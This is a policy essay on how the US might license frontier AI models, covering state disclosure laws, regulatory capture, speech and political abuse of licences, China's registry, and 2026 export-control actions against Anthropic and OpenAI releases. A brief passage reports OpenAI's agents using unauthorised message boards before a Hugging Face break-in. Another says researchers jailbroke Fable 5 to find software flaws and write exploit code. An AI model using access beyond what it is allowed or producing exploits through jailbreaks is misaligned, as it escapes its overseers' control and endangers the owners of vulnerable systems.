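They also ask whether a rule about AI is the right tool. In a widely reported 2023 experiment, chatbots pointed students towards pandemic viruses. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good than controls on models. The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker now, because developers can no longer rule out from their own tests that their models help novices. The case for controlling suppliers holds up better, because a company that screens DNA orders can stop a customer whether the advice came from an American model, a Chinese model or a book.

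Three states have passed disclosure laws for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. All three make developers publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents. California and Illinois generally allow 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an independent audit. California and New York considered one but dropped it, in New York's case after fierce opposition. Only California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. None of the laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down, which was among the most disputed parts of S.B. 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

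The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If the company had noticed this then and the law had counted it as an incident, a 15-day deadline would have passed well before the attack in July. Both conditions are doubtful. The state laws define catastrophic risk by dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage, and using a message board causes neither, so a law meant to give early warning would have to cover near misses explicitly.

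Registration would fill a different gap by showing officials which developers the California and New York laws cover. Those laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. As of May 2026, CSIS could find only three such models in Epoch AI's public list, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The count is probably low more because companies disclose little about their training than because few models qualify. Officials could check a register against the records of data centres, but it wouldn't show whether a model is dangerous.

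Liability requires no new agency, and it applies to models of any size. It works best when the victim can show who caused the harm and the company can pay. A $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt any developer, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make a developer take the full loss into account. A small firm with few assets has even less to lose. Insurance requirements would help with medium-sized losses.

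Of the milder rules, a power to halt a single dangerous model is closest to a licence, but officials must act and give reasons before a developer has to stop. The FAA has a similar power to ground aircraft. An AI agency would depend on others to tell it what's wrong, so the power would be of little use without incident reports or audits.

| Rule | What it would probably catch | What it would miss | Power the government needs |
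|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Poor safety plans; incidents that the company notices | Whatever the company doesn't know or leaves out | To demand documents and fine firms that lie |
| Registration | Large training runs, before they start | Small or hidden runs; which of the runs are dangerous | To keep a list and inspect data centres' records |
| Independent audit | Broken promises and faulty safeguards, such as the long gap in Anthropic's filters | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for | To give auditors access to models and records |
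| Liability | Harm with a known cause and a solvent company | Losses greater than the company is worth | Courts |
| Order to halt one model | A hosted model that officials know to be dangerous | Models they haven't heard about; downloaded weights | To stop a company quickly, with reasons a court can review |
| Licence | Applicants that can't satisfy the agency in advance | Developers abroad; hidden runs; small models | To refuse, or simply not to answer |

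For hosted models, registration, incident reports, audits and halt orders would together do much of what a licence does. The case for going further is clearest for open weights, because a halt order can't recall weights that have already been released. Even then, a legislature could stop short of a licence by requiring developers to give notice, say 60 days ahead, and letting them publish unless the agency objected in time. The 1938 drug law worked in roughly this way and had the same weakness, which is that a release goes ahead by default if the agency is too slow to object.

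Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who wrote the Brookings essay, would rely on standards that bind everyone who offers AI. Industry, government and civil society would draft them together, and a new agency would approve and enforce them. The standards would address effects rather than methods, much as a building code requires a house to withstand an earthquake without specifying how to drive a nail. They would cover the small and open models that a licence for the largest developers leaves out.

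However, his examples support his case less than he suggests, because they are standards with an approval step. Builders in most American cities need a permit before they start and an inspection before anyone moves in, and the FCC had to approve Tickle Me Elmo before shops could sell it. Without that step, an agency enforces a standard by punishing people who break it, which works for fraud and discrimination but is not much use against a single enormous harm.

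### Build the capacity first

Congress could also prepare to regulate without yet deciding how strictly. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend building an expert agency now, with reporting rules, whistleblower protections, secure channels to allied governments and the ability to test models before release. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. Their main reason for starting now is that hiring people who can judge a frontier model takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence won't have the staff to act on it.

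The proposal is close to Casper and colleagues' case for process rules, and its advantage is that people can support it even if they disagree about the danger. Two of the measures are less mild than they sound. Mandatory testing before release can delay a launch, and officials who can update definitions quickly can also stretch them. Congress could reduce the second problem by letting the agency propose changes but requiring a congressional vote to approve them.

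This capacity wouldn't preserve every option. Barnett points out that some developments are nearly impossible to reverse, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights or the discovery of a much cheaper way to train one. To keep a strict licence possible later, he proposes that governments start locating existing chips now, discourage direct sales to small buyers, keep chip production in a few places and fund research on monitoring. These steps cost much less than a licence but more than hiring experts, and any later administration could use a tracking system built as a precaution. A legislator who thinks she may one day want to stop a training run should probably fund some of these steps, but if she can't imagine voting for that, she has little reason to go beyond the reports, audits and staff.

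## Trace how licensing power can spread into business, speech and politics

A license condition on a frontier model affects everyone who uses the model to write essays, draft contracts, look up symptoms, teach algebra or repair code, whereas an FDA condition on a heart drug affects people with heart disease. If an agency made a model refuse detailed questions about viruses, the model would refuse nurses, vaccine researchers and novelists as well as terrorists, whether or not the agency intended to regulate their work. Jennifer Huddleston argued in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) that because AI is a general-purpose technology, its regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy.

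A licence also gives officials influence over matters that its conditions don't cover. The 40-person firm from the earlier example would lose about $92 million if its chips stood idle for 60 days. Suppose an official hints that the firm's model is unfair to the president's party. Changing the model would cost $1 million, but if the firm thinks ignoring the hint would add even 2 percentage points to the chance of a 60-day delay, its expected loss from ignoring it is about $1.8 million, so it should give in. The official never issues an order, so the firm has nothing to appeal against. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. A narrowly written statute can rule out most unwanted conditions but does much less to prevent jawboning.

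### Business

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want to be regulated, because a government can legally keep out new competitors and a cartel can't. This challenged the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Industries tend to get the rules they want because they care more than anyone else does. If a rule added $5 a year to what each of 200 million people pay for AI, four companies could share $1 billion. Each company's $250 million would justify hiring lobbyists, but hardly anyone would write to Congress about $5. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

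In *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity applied this argument to Sam Altman's Senate testimony, saying that he could easily favour licensing because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. The simplest barrier is the cost of applying. If an application cost $20 million, that would be 0.4% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, but 7% of the 40-person firm's $280 million training run. Huddleston expects some start-ups to sell themselves to larger companies rather than bear such costs.

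Altman's later change of mind counts against the simplest version of this story, because if licensing clearly benefited OpenAI, he would probably still have been asking for it in 2025. But a company that opposes an agency can still capture it later, once it has to deal with the agency every week.

David Moss and the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that critics often assume capture on thin evidence. Carpenter would want critics to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately pushed it there. Capture can also end. Congress voted in 1978 to let airlines choose their own routes and fares, although most of the big airlines objected, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed a few years later.

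The best measurements of what licences do to a market come from occupations. About one in five American workers needs a government licence to do their job, but states often differ on which jobs require one. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, while Wisconsin doesn't. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) used these differences to estimate the effects of licensing an occupation. Wages rose by 15% and employment fell by 29%. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests that quality improved or that they believed it had, but this made up for only 80% of the rise in prices. For workers, higher wages covered about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

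Direct measures of quality are often less favorable to licensing. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found in 2000 that Air Force recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth, although dental care cost more in those states. Kleiner, quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, summarized the research as showing that licensing brings "little improvement to service quality, health, and safety".

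Applying the 12% to AI would be a mistake. Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others don't, and their figures suggest that licensing does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine. They also left out harm to third parties, such as a pedestrian hit by something falling from a building site. An AI licence would be meant mainly to protect third parties, since an engineered epidemic would also kill people who weren't the developer's customers.

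The effect of occupational licensing on newcomers would probably carry over to AI. Kleiner and Soltas note that people already in an occupation often support licensing because the new rules may exempt them and leave later entrants to bear the cost. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft exempted existing AI systems, so the leading companies could have kept selling theirs while a newcomer waited for permits.

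Fees can give a regulator a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank supervisors were funded partly by fees from the banks they supervised, and a bank could to some extent choose its supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, paid 12–15% of that office's revenue, according to a Senate investigation. Examiners kept finding serious problems with Washington Mutual's loans, but their superiors did little about them. In September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, and two years later Congress voted to abolish the office.

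An AI developer couldn't switch to a friendlier agency unless Congress created two, so the danger is smaller. But an AI agency would collect fees from only a handful of large developers, and losing one would noticeably reduce its budget. Supporters of fees usually argue that they spare taxpayers and stop a hostile Congress from underfunding the agency. Fees also make licences harder to repeal. The Pioneer Institute, another free-market group, reports that state legislators have resisted cutting back occupational licences because they value the revenue.

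### Speech

England licensed printing for most of the period from 1538 to 1695. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, judges approved law books, a secretary of state approved books on history and politics, and bishops approved most of the rest. The act also limited the number of master printers to 20. The printers' and booksellers' guild, the Stationers' Company, gave the government inexpensive enforcement by helping to search for illegal presses, and in return it held a near-monopoly on the trade.

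The act lapsed in 1695 because the House of Commons refused to renew it. The Commons' objections were mostly about the monopoly, the searches and the delays to imported books, and had little to do with freedom of expression. New newspapers appeared within months. The government could still prosecute printers for seditious libel, but only after publication.

A printing press resembles a general-purpose model because the same machine could produce a sermon, an almanac or a call to rebellion. English press licensing is weak evidence that safety rules turn into censorship, though, because the Crown wanted to control opinion from the start. American broadcasting is better evidence because its licensing had a technical purpose. Congress set up a proper licensing system in 1927 to stop radio stations from drowning each other out. The law required the regulator to serve the "public interest" and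 explicitly denied it any power of censorship.

In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel angered conservatives with remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said on a podcast that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many stations that carried the show, said it would stop airing it, and ABC suspended Kimmel for almost a week. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover at the time, but denied that the FCC had influenced its decision.

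Carr went further in April 2026, when he ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply early for new licences. *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the order came a day after President Trump and his wife called on ABC to fire Kimmel, and that no major broadcaster had received one like it in 50 years. The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). Carr said the review concerned diversity programmes at ABC's owner, Disney, but in July he suggested that ABC's refusal to broadcast a speech by Trump could also affect the renewals (Reason, *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect*, 2026).

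A federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences on 25 November. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she found the review was retaliation for ABC's speech and counted eleven calls by Trump in two years for the FCC to take away the network's licences. In CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*, a lawyer for the network compares waiting for a decision to sitting with its "head on a guillotine". Carr argued that the FCC hadn't decided anything yet (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). AliKhan replied that the review alone was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

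ABC's lawyers told the court that the pressure had already changed what the network aired. Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate ran on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections.

The best reply is that the system worked, though ABC waited seven months for the ruling and the elections were over by then. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged". But AliKhan declined to forbid informal threats, because ABC hadn't specified what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC says the ruling is wrong and expects to win in the end. A seven-month wait would hurt an AI company more than a television network, because AI models go out of date so quickly.

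An AI agency with a narrower standard than "public interest" would have fewer excuses to interfere. But some proposals are just as vague, including New York's bill and parts of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

### The "woke AI" order

The federal government already sets a political condition for AI models, but only for those it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires these models to be truthful and neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That December the budget office issued a memo on how to apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the rule without mentioning DEI. Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts, with terms that let them cancel if a vendor refuses to correct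 a breach.

The memo is fairly mild. It excludes private uses of AI, discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it as too weak because vendors can evaluate their own models. As a customer, the government is entitled to choose a chatbot that avoids a certain tone, just as a church school can choose its own textbooks.

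The same sentence would have a much larger effect in a deployment licence, because a developer that lost the licence would be barred from selling to anyone, not only to the federal government. "Ideological dogma" has no definition that both parties would accept, so the meaning of the rule could change with each election. A Democratic administration could keep the wording but name climate denial as the dogma instead of DEI. FIRE, a free speech organisation, warns of engineers having to reshape their models "to fit every new political climate".

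### Politics

Presidents and other politicians have used licences to help friends and hurt critics. In 1943 Lady Bird Johnson, whose husband Lyndon was then a congressman, bought a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas. The FCC approved the sale within weeks and soon let the station broadcast at night on a better frequency. The family later owned the city's only commercial television station for many years. Lyndon Johnson's biographer Robert Caro attributes much of this to Johnson's influence at the FCC, though officials involved denied favouritism.

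In September 1972, during the Watergate scandal, Richard Nixon said on tape that *The Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television stations had to renew their licences. Over the following months, several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The FCC renewed both, but the dispute lasted more than two years, and the *Post*'s publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at over $1 million.

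Officials appointed by Democrats have also mixed politics with permits. In October 2024 the California Coastal Commission, which protects the shoreline, voted against letting SpaceX launch more rockets from a military base. Several commissioners had complained about Elon Musk's political posts and his part in the presidential campaign. The commission also had ordinary environmental objections, so it's hard to say how much the politics mattered.

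Control over AI releases would offer similar opportunities. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in releases its own. The think tank was responding to federal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which Lee (2026) had described in similar terms in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

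Early access to powerful models is a newer kind of favour. Developers sometimes give a model to a few trusted users before releasing it to the public, so that defenders have time to prepare. The Center for American Progress points out that if officials choose those users, they could give access to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. At the pace of progress METR has measured, a six-week head start would mean having a model that handles tasks about a third longer than the best one available to everyone else. That is a modest advantage for writing campaign leaflets, but it could be a large one for finding security flaws in an opponent's computers.

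There are good reasons for releasing AI models in stages, and somebody has to choose who gets access first. A power company or a hospital network has a better claim than a political party committee. A published list of eligible groups would remove most of the opportunity for favours, though some choices would still be secret for security reasons.

Officials might also demand the models themselves. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make advanced AI developers give the energy secretary their code, training data and weights on request. Companies that deployed a system without complying would face fines of $1 million a day. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (Reason, 2025). Inspectors may need this access to test a model properly, but it would also give a member of the president's cabinet copies of every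 leading model.

### China's registry

China already runs a system that combines safety checks with political censorship. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this filing works much like a deployment licence, because the company must submit a safety assessment and wait for a number before it launches. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration with local officials. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* adds that live products must display the model's name and number.

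The assessment covers 29 types of illegal or unhealthy content under the 2024 rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Violations of "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, come first on the list, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also answer at least 95% of a second set, some of them about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. China has since adopted a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect in November 2025.

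The system has grown quickly. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports that companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025. The regulator's latest notice, Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 registered apps. The regulator added 133 services in September and October, about two a day.

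The models' answers reflect the political rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several companies' models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's model refused fewer than 3% of requests, but the refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and suffering under communist rule. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how readily 19 models help with propaganda campaigns, found that two Chinese developers' models seemed safer than most partly because they refused to repeat criticism of China, including claims that appear in mainstream Western reporting. A regulator that judged models only by how often they refused would have rewarded that censorship as a safety measure.

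The registry affects business too. Apple registered its AI service for iPhones in July 2026 with support from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). Tablets and laptops followed in November (EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026)). The iPhone registration came 21 months after Apple launched the service in the United States in October 2024, though trade disputes may explain part of the delay.

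China shows that an agency can run political tests and safety tests through the same office, on the same form, without much extra effort. But it is a poor guide to what the United States would do, because its government censored newspapers and websites long before it had AI to censor, and DeepSeek would probably avoid the same subjects without a registry. Supporters of licensing can also take some encouragement from China. Its agency approves two services a day, so licensing evidently doesn't have to bring an industry to a halt, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models in the world. But the rules apply to public services rather than to training, so they provide little evidence of what a development licence would do.

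### India's two-week permit rule

India briefly tried something similar without a statute. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms in an advisory that they needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory didn't specify what test a model had to pass or how soon the ministry would answer.

The timing made the advisory look political. A week earlier, Google's Gemini had given an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had accused Google of breaking the law. A national election was due that spring. The advisory also warned platforms not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections.

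Technology founders protested, and the minister said within days that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but still asked for unreliable models to be labelled. Critics of licensing can point out how easily a government announced the rule, though supporters can reply that public objections quickly ended it. The rule was probably easy to withdraw because the scheme was so new. There was no agency with staff to protect, and no company had yet obtained a permit that it wanted its competitors to need.

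### Do licences always spread?

People who warn of a slippery slope need to explain how one law would lead to another. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One is that the first law makes the next one cheaper. For example, if the government already tracks every large cluster of chips to enforce a licence, it could enforce a later ban on an unpopular kind of model at little extra cost. Another is that the first law changes attitudes, and people come to regard needing permission as normal.

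The Pioneer Institute reports that licensing laws covered 5% of American workers in the 1950s and now cover at least 20%. The increase came mostly from states licensing more occupations. The record is mixed on whether a single licence also acquires new purposes.

| Licence | What officials check | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial truck driving | Health, knowledge and driving skill | The tests stayed narrow, but states can suspend a licence over unpaid child support | Anyone who passes the tests can get one; losing it is a handy threat |
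| Aircraft designs | Detailed engineering requirements | Stayed narrow | Published tests; officials have no say in who flies or why |
| Dangerous pathogens | Laboratory security and criminal records | Stayed fairly narrow | The law lists who is barred |
| Concealed guns in California before 2022 | Whether the applicant had "good cause" | At least one sheriff favoured her donors | Each sheriff decided what counted as a good cause |
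| US broadcasting | Technical rules and the "public interest" | Pressure on news and comedy | A vague standard applied to companies that produce speech |

California let county sheriffs decide who could carry a concealed gun, while most other states issued permits under fixed criteria that left local officials little room to grant them as favours. In 2022 a jury found that Laurie Smith had committed corruption and misconduct as sheriff of Santa Clara County, partly by giving permits to her political supporters.

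Licensing power can spread even when the test for a licence is fixed. The road test for truck drivers has no political questions, but drivers who lose their licences lose their living, so threatening to suspend a licence is a convenient way to enforce unrelated duties. In 1996 Congress required states to be able to suspend driving and professional licences over unpaid child support. Most people would approve of that purpose, but the threat of losing an AI licence would be even stronger, and it could be used for purposes many of them would dislike.

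Frontier AI has few of the features that kept the other licences narrow. Its safety tests are weak, so officials would have to use their own judgement where the FAA can rely on measurements. It has only a few applicants, which makes it hard to show that the agency treated one worse than the others. AI models also produce speech. A licence that covered only the security of a model's weights and its ability to help with biological weapons would resemble the pathogen rules and probably stay fairly narrow. A licence that depended on whether a model was beneficial or trustworthy would be much closer to a broadcasting licence.

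### The power companies already have

Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that somebody already controls these models. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that if most people use models from a small group of developers, those developers will define the limits of acceptable speech and may influence opinions on a massive scale. They were arguing against licensing, which they expected to reduce the number of developers, but training costs have kept that number small even without licensing.

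Unelected AI companies decide what their models will refuse to discuss, and sometimes who gets the best ones first, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 by invitation. A customer refused access usually has no right to a hearing or to see the company's records. ABC could sue the FCC for retaliating against its speech, but someone whose chatbot won't discuss a subject can't sue the developer for censorship. An agency would at least have to answer to Congress and the courts.

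Licensing would still leave companies deciding what their models refuse, and it would give officials a say as well. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as fines and prison, and their rules bind every developer at once. If Anthropic's model won't discuss a subject, a customer can try OpenAI's or download an open-weight one, but a licence condition forbidding the subject would make every licensed American model avoid it.

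The reply is therefore weak while several developers compete closely, but it would become much stronger if one pulled far ahead. That developer's customers would then have no alternative, and it might become powerful enough to pressure the government. Until that happens, a law could make developers publish their rules on refusals and early access and give customers a way to challenge them. This would hold companies accountable for those decisions without giving officials the power to stop a release.

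## Examine a working case: US control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government took two of the world's best AI models off the market for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. Officials did this with an export rule and a series of requests, although Congress had never passed a law on licensing AI. The episode is the best evidence so far of how an American government might use the power to license AI, and of how much of that power it already has.

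### The order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's first fears to this model. Officials drafted an executive order, and some publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The White House shelved that draft in May, and President Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

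The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days and to work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press reports generally describe them as the 30 days before public release. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it about six weeks after the government did.

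That part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise is weaker than it sounds, because another clause preserves every power agencies have under other laws, and under a third, nobody can enforce the order in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in any country. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an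 analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

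Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), he allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about which others could use it.

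Lutnick's second letter also had conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. The department could impose the licence requirement again if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will give government testers earlier access to important new models, and computing power for research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

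### GPT-5.6 and the promises that followed

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

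CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general sale the next day, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI waited for permission even though no law required it to.

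At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order, S&P Global (2026) reports. His answer explains why a company might wait, and it is the strongest evidence that the scheme wasn't really voluntary, because his office administers the rules that had just shut down Fable.

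In early August, officials invited the leading developers to read a draft of the framework the order called for. The administration reportedly finished it that month but declined to publish it. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

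The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

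On paper, the accord is much milder than the June controls because it doesn't require companies to get permission for anything. It resembles the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommended, except that it has no basis in statute and the signatories know what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

### How an export rule can work as a licence

Export law normally works from a list of more than 3,000 items, and a company needs a licence from BIS to send a listed item to certain countries. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export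 Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Two features of the law made a rule about foreigners apply to everyone. First, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Second, the penalties can be criminal, so a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign has to stop serving all of them. From the evening of 12 June, Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its best public model to anyone. In practice, this was a licensing requirement for deployment, imposed three days after the model's release.

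The legality of this is doubtful. Three days after the letter, the law professor Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The model's weights clearly count as technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Customers receive only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, rather than foreigners in general. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

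The government has two reasonable replies. Foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access may give away part of the technology. Some of the model's answers, such as working code for an attack, might also be controlled technology. But as Rozenshtein notes, the second reply justifies banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters can't stop those answers, which was in dispute.

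A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on it. Export law also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, which leaves a company to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

### The other laws a president could use

Before any of this happened, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, looked for existing laws that could support a system for licensing AI chips, training and releases. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a complete system would need new legislation, but that several existing laws could support parts of it. It also correctly predicted new uses of export controls.

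| Law | What officials could try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | Published software is generally exempt |
| Defense Production Act: information | Make developers report training runs and test results, as President Biden did | Officials learn about a model but can't stop it |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Reserve scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions | No president has used this power since the Cold War |
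| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Protect competitors from antitrust suits if they agree on safety standards or a slower pace | The companies have to agree |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Congress exempted "informational materials" |

The most important exemption here is for published software, so export rules generally don't apply to a model's weights once the developer has posted them for anyone to download. The informal system of 2026 therefore affects hosted models such as Fable most and open-weight models hardly at all.

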